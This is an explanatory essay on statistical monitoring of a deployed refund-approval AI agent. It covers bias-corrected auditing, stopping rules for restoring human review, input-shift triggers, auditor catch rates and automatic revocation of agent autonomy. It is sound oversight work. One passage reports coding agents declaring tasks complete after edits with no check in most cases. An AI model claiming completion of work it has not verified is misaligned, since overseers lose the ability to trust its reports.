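A second model could judge all 20,000 claims cheaply, but its judgments may be biased. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a small set of human labels to correct the bias. Suppose the second model marks 1.5% of the unaudited claims as wrong. It also marks 1.4% of 1,000 audited claims as wrong, while the auditors find that 0.9% of them are wrong. The model overstates the error rate on the audited claims by 0.5 percentage points, so the corrected estimate for the unaudited claims is 1.0%.

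The method was tested on a small language model that began to receive harder questions at step 200. Each step provided one true label and 15 labels from another model. The error rate passed the permitted level at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 using the true labels alone. With stronger labelling models, the alarm came at about step 450.

The gain is modest, and the experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm by default, much higher than 5%. In a similar test on images, a method that used no true labels never raised an alarm. A second model can therefore make an audit more efficient, but the retailer still needs people to check some claims.

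### A rule for bringing reviewers back

Podkopaev and Ramdas give the basic form of a stopping rule. The operator raises a warning when

L > U + tolerance,

where L is the lower end of the confidence sequence for the current error rate, and U is the upper confidence bound from the original calibration test. With a bound of 0.68% and a tolerance of 0.32 points, the retailer would act once L exceeded 1%. They also allow a fixed limit, which suits the retailer's 1% better.

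This rule leaves human review off until the evidence shows that doing so is unsafe. Election auditors using *RiLACS* (2021), a method for checking election results with sampled ballots, do the opposite and certify a result only once the whole confidence interval supports it. For refunds, the same standard would mean restoring review whenever the data could not show an error rate below 1%. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5% would need about 1,200 checks to pass even a single planned test.

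The retailer can combine the two rules. Clerks resume their reviews if the whole interval lies above 1%, the threshold stays in use if the whole interval lies below 1%, and the retailer enlarges the audit if the interval includes 1%. For an action where one error could cost millions, the stricter rule is the better choice throughout.

The audited error rate should not be the only trigger, because it responds slowly:

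| Trigger | How the retailer detects it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Rising audited error | The confidence sequence lies above 1% | Clerks review all claims |
| Changed inputs | More missing-parcel claims, new products, a shift in the scores | A larger audit of the affected claims, or review if the calibration set had none like them |
| New model, prompt or tool | A log of releases | Review until the new version passes its own test |

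An operator can detect input changes within hours, because doing so needs no labels. But many changes are harmless, and restoring review after each one would waste a lot of clerks' time. People are also poor at guessing which changes matter. When Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted images of handwritten digits in several ways, shifting the digit looked like the mildest change but reduced the network's accuracy the most. So a changed input usually calls for more auditing before the operator restores review. A new version of the agent is different, because the old record comes from another system.

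Review can resume for only some decisions. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) marks individual thresholds as unreliable when they violate the risk limit, so the retailer could move to a stricter threshold that still passes.

The retailer must also be able to carry out its rule. Reviewing 20,000 claims a month at ten minutes each takes about 3,300 hours, the work of roughly 21 full-time clerks. If the retailer has dismissed those clerks, an alarm will leave it with a queue of unpaid customers. Jarmak warns that the people who remain may lose the skill to handle failures they rarely see, and recommends testing the route by sending a real rejection through it. An audit of an approval queue that Jarmak built found scripts that skipped the human check when a component was missing.

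### Missed, late and irreversible errors

Auditors may miss rare errors, as clerks tend to. If they caught only 13.6% of errors, like the testers in Anthropic's study, a true error rate of 1% would be measured as about 0.14%, and an audit of 200 claims would have only a 24% chance of finding any error. The retailer should plant known errors in the audit to measure the auditors' catch rate. It can also afford to check each audited claim much more thoroughly than when clerks reviewed every claim. At $40 each, 200 claims cost $8,000 a month to audit, a tenth of the cost of full review, and that pays for someone to call the courier or study the photograph.

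Auditors can also mark correct decisions as wrong. If the agent's error rate is 0.5% and the auditors wrongly fault another 0.5% of claims, the audit will show an error rate of 1%. A second person should check each reported error, which takes little time because there are so few. The same person should also recheck some of the decisions the first auditor marked correct, to look for missed errors.

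Some outcomes arrive late. A bank may take two months to report that a customer used a stolen card, and by then the agent has decided another 40,000 claims. Jarmak insists that late outcomes be linked to the original decision, because otherwise failures found after the review window count as successes. The retailer should also compare each month's claims at the same age. If April's claims show an error rate of 0.8% after 90 days and June's show 0.3% after 30, the agent hasn't necessarily improved. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method can use labels that arrive in delayed batches, but the delay also postpones any alarm based on them.

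An audit comes too late to prevent irreversible harm, such as deleting the only copy of the payment records. The retailer can sometimes create time for a check, for example by keeping deleted files for 30 days or holding large refunds for 48 hours while auditors examine a sample. Where it can't, the argument for human approval beforehand still applies.

### Withdrawing autonomy automatically

A rule that automatically revokes an agent's autonomy prevents managers who enjoy the savings from explaining an alarm away. Khan and K S (2026) propose such a rule for coding agents in *Soei*. Their scheme has five levels of autonomy, from suggesting code to merging and deploying it unattended. An agent earns a level for one class of task by meeting set targets, and loses it when new evidence shows that a measure has passed its limit, for instance after a model upgrade. The highest level requires "automatic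 revocation on regression".

One measure used by Khan and K S of Intel is the share of coding episodes that end with no check after the last edit. They estimate it at 23.4% in 45 real sessions. The agents also marked 322 tasks complete after editing code, and only 42% of those had any check between the edit and the claim. For agents that build on one another's work, they propose a target of 95%. The sessions came from one developer, and an unchecked edit isn't necessarily wrong. Their prototype records the evidence, but they haven't built the part that would enforce the levels.

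Jarmak would instead match the response to the cause of the failure, which might mean recalibration, a narrower task, a new fixed rule or more human review. An operator can combine the two approaches by withdrawing autonomy first and investigating afterwards. For the retailer, a month of unnecessary review wastes about $40,000 if the error rate is 0.5%, while ignoring a true alarm loses about $80,000 a month if the rate is 2%.

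Both figures assume that clerks catch every error. If they catch 13.6%, restoring review at a 2% error rate prevents about $22,000 of losses a month and costs $80,000 in wages. The retailer would do better to return to the previous version of the agent, if that version still passes its tests, or to delay payment on the affected claims until it finds the fault.

Once human review has ended, outsiders can judge a system's performance only if its operator publishes results, as Waymo does with its crash comparisons. Wrongly paid refunds are easier to overlook than serious crashes, so a retailer's published error rate would mean little without the number of claims audited, how the retailer chose them, and the measured share of errors its auditors catch.
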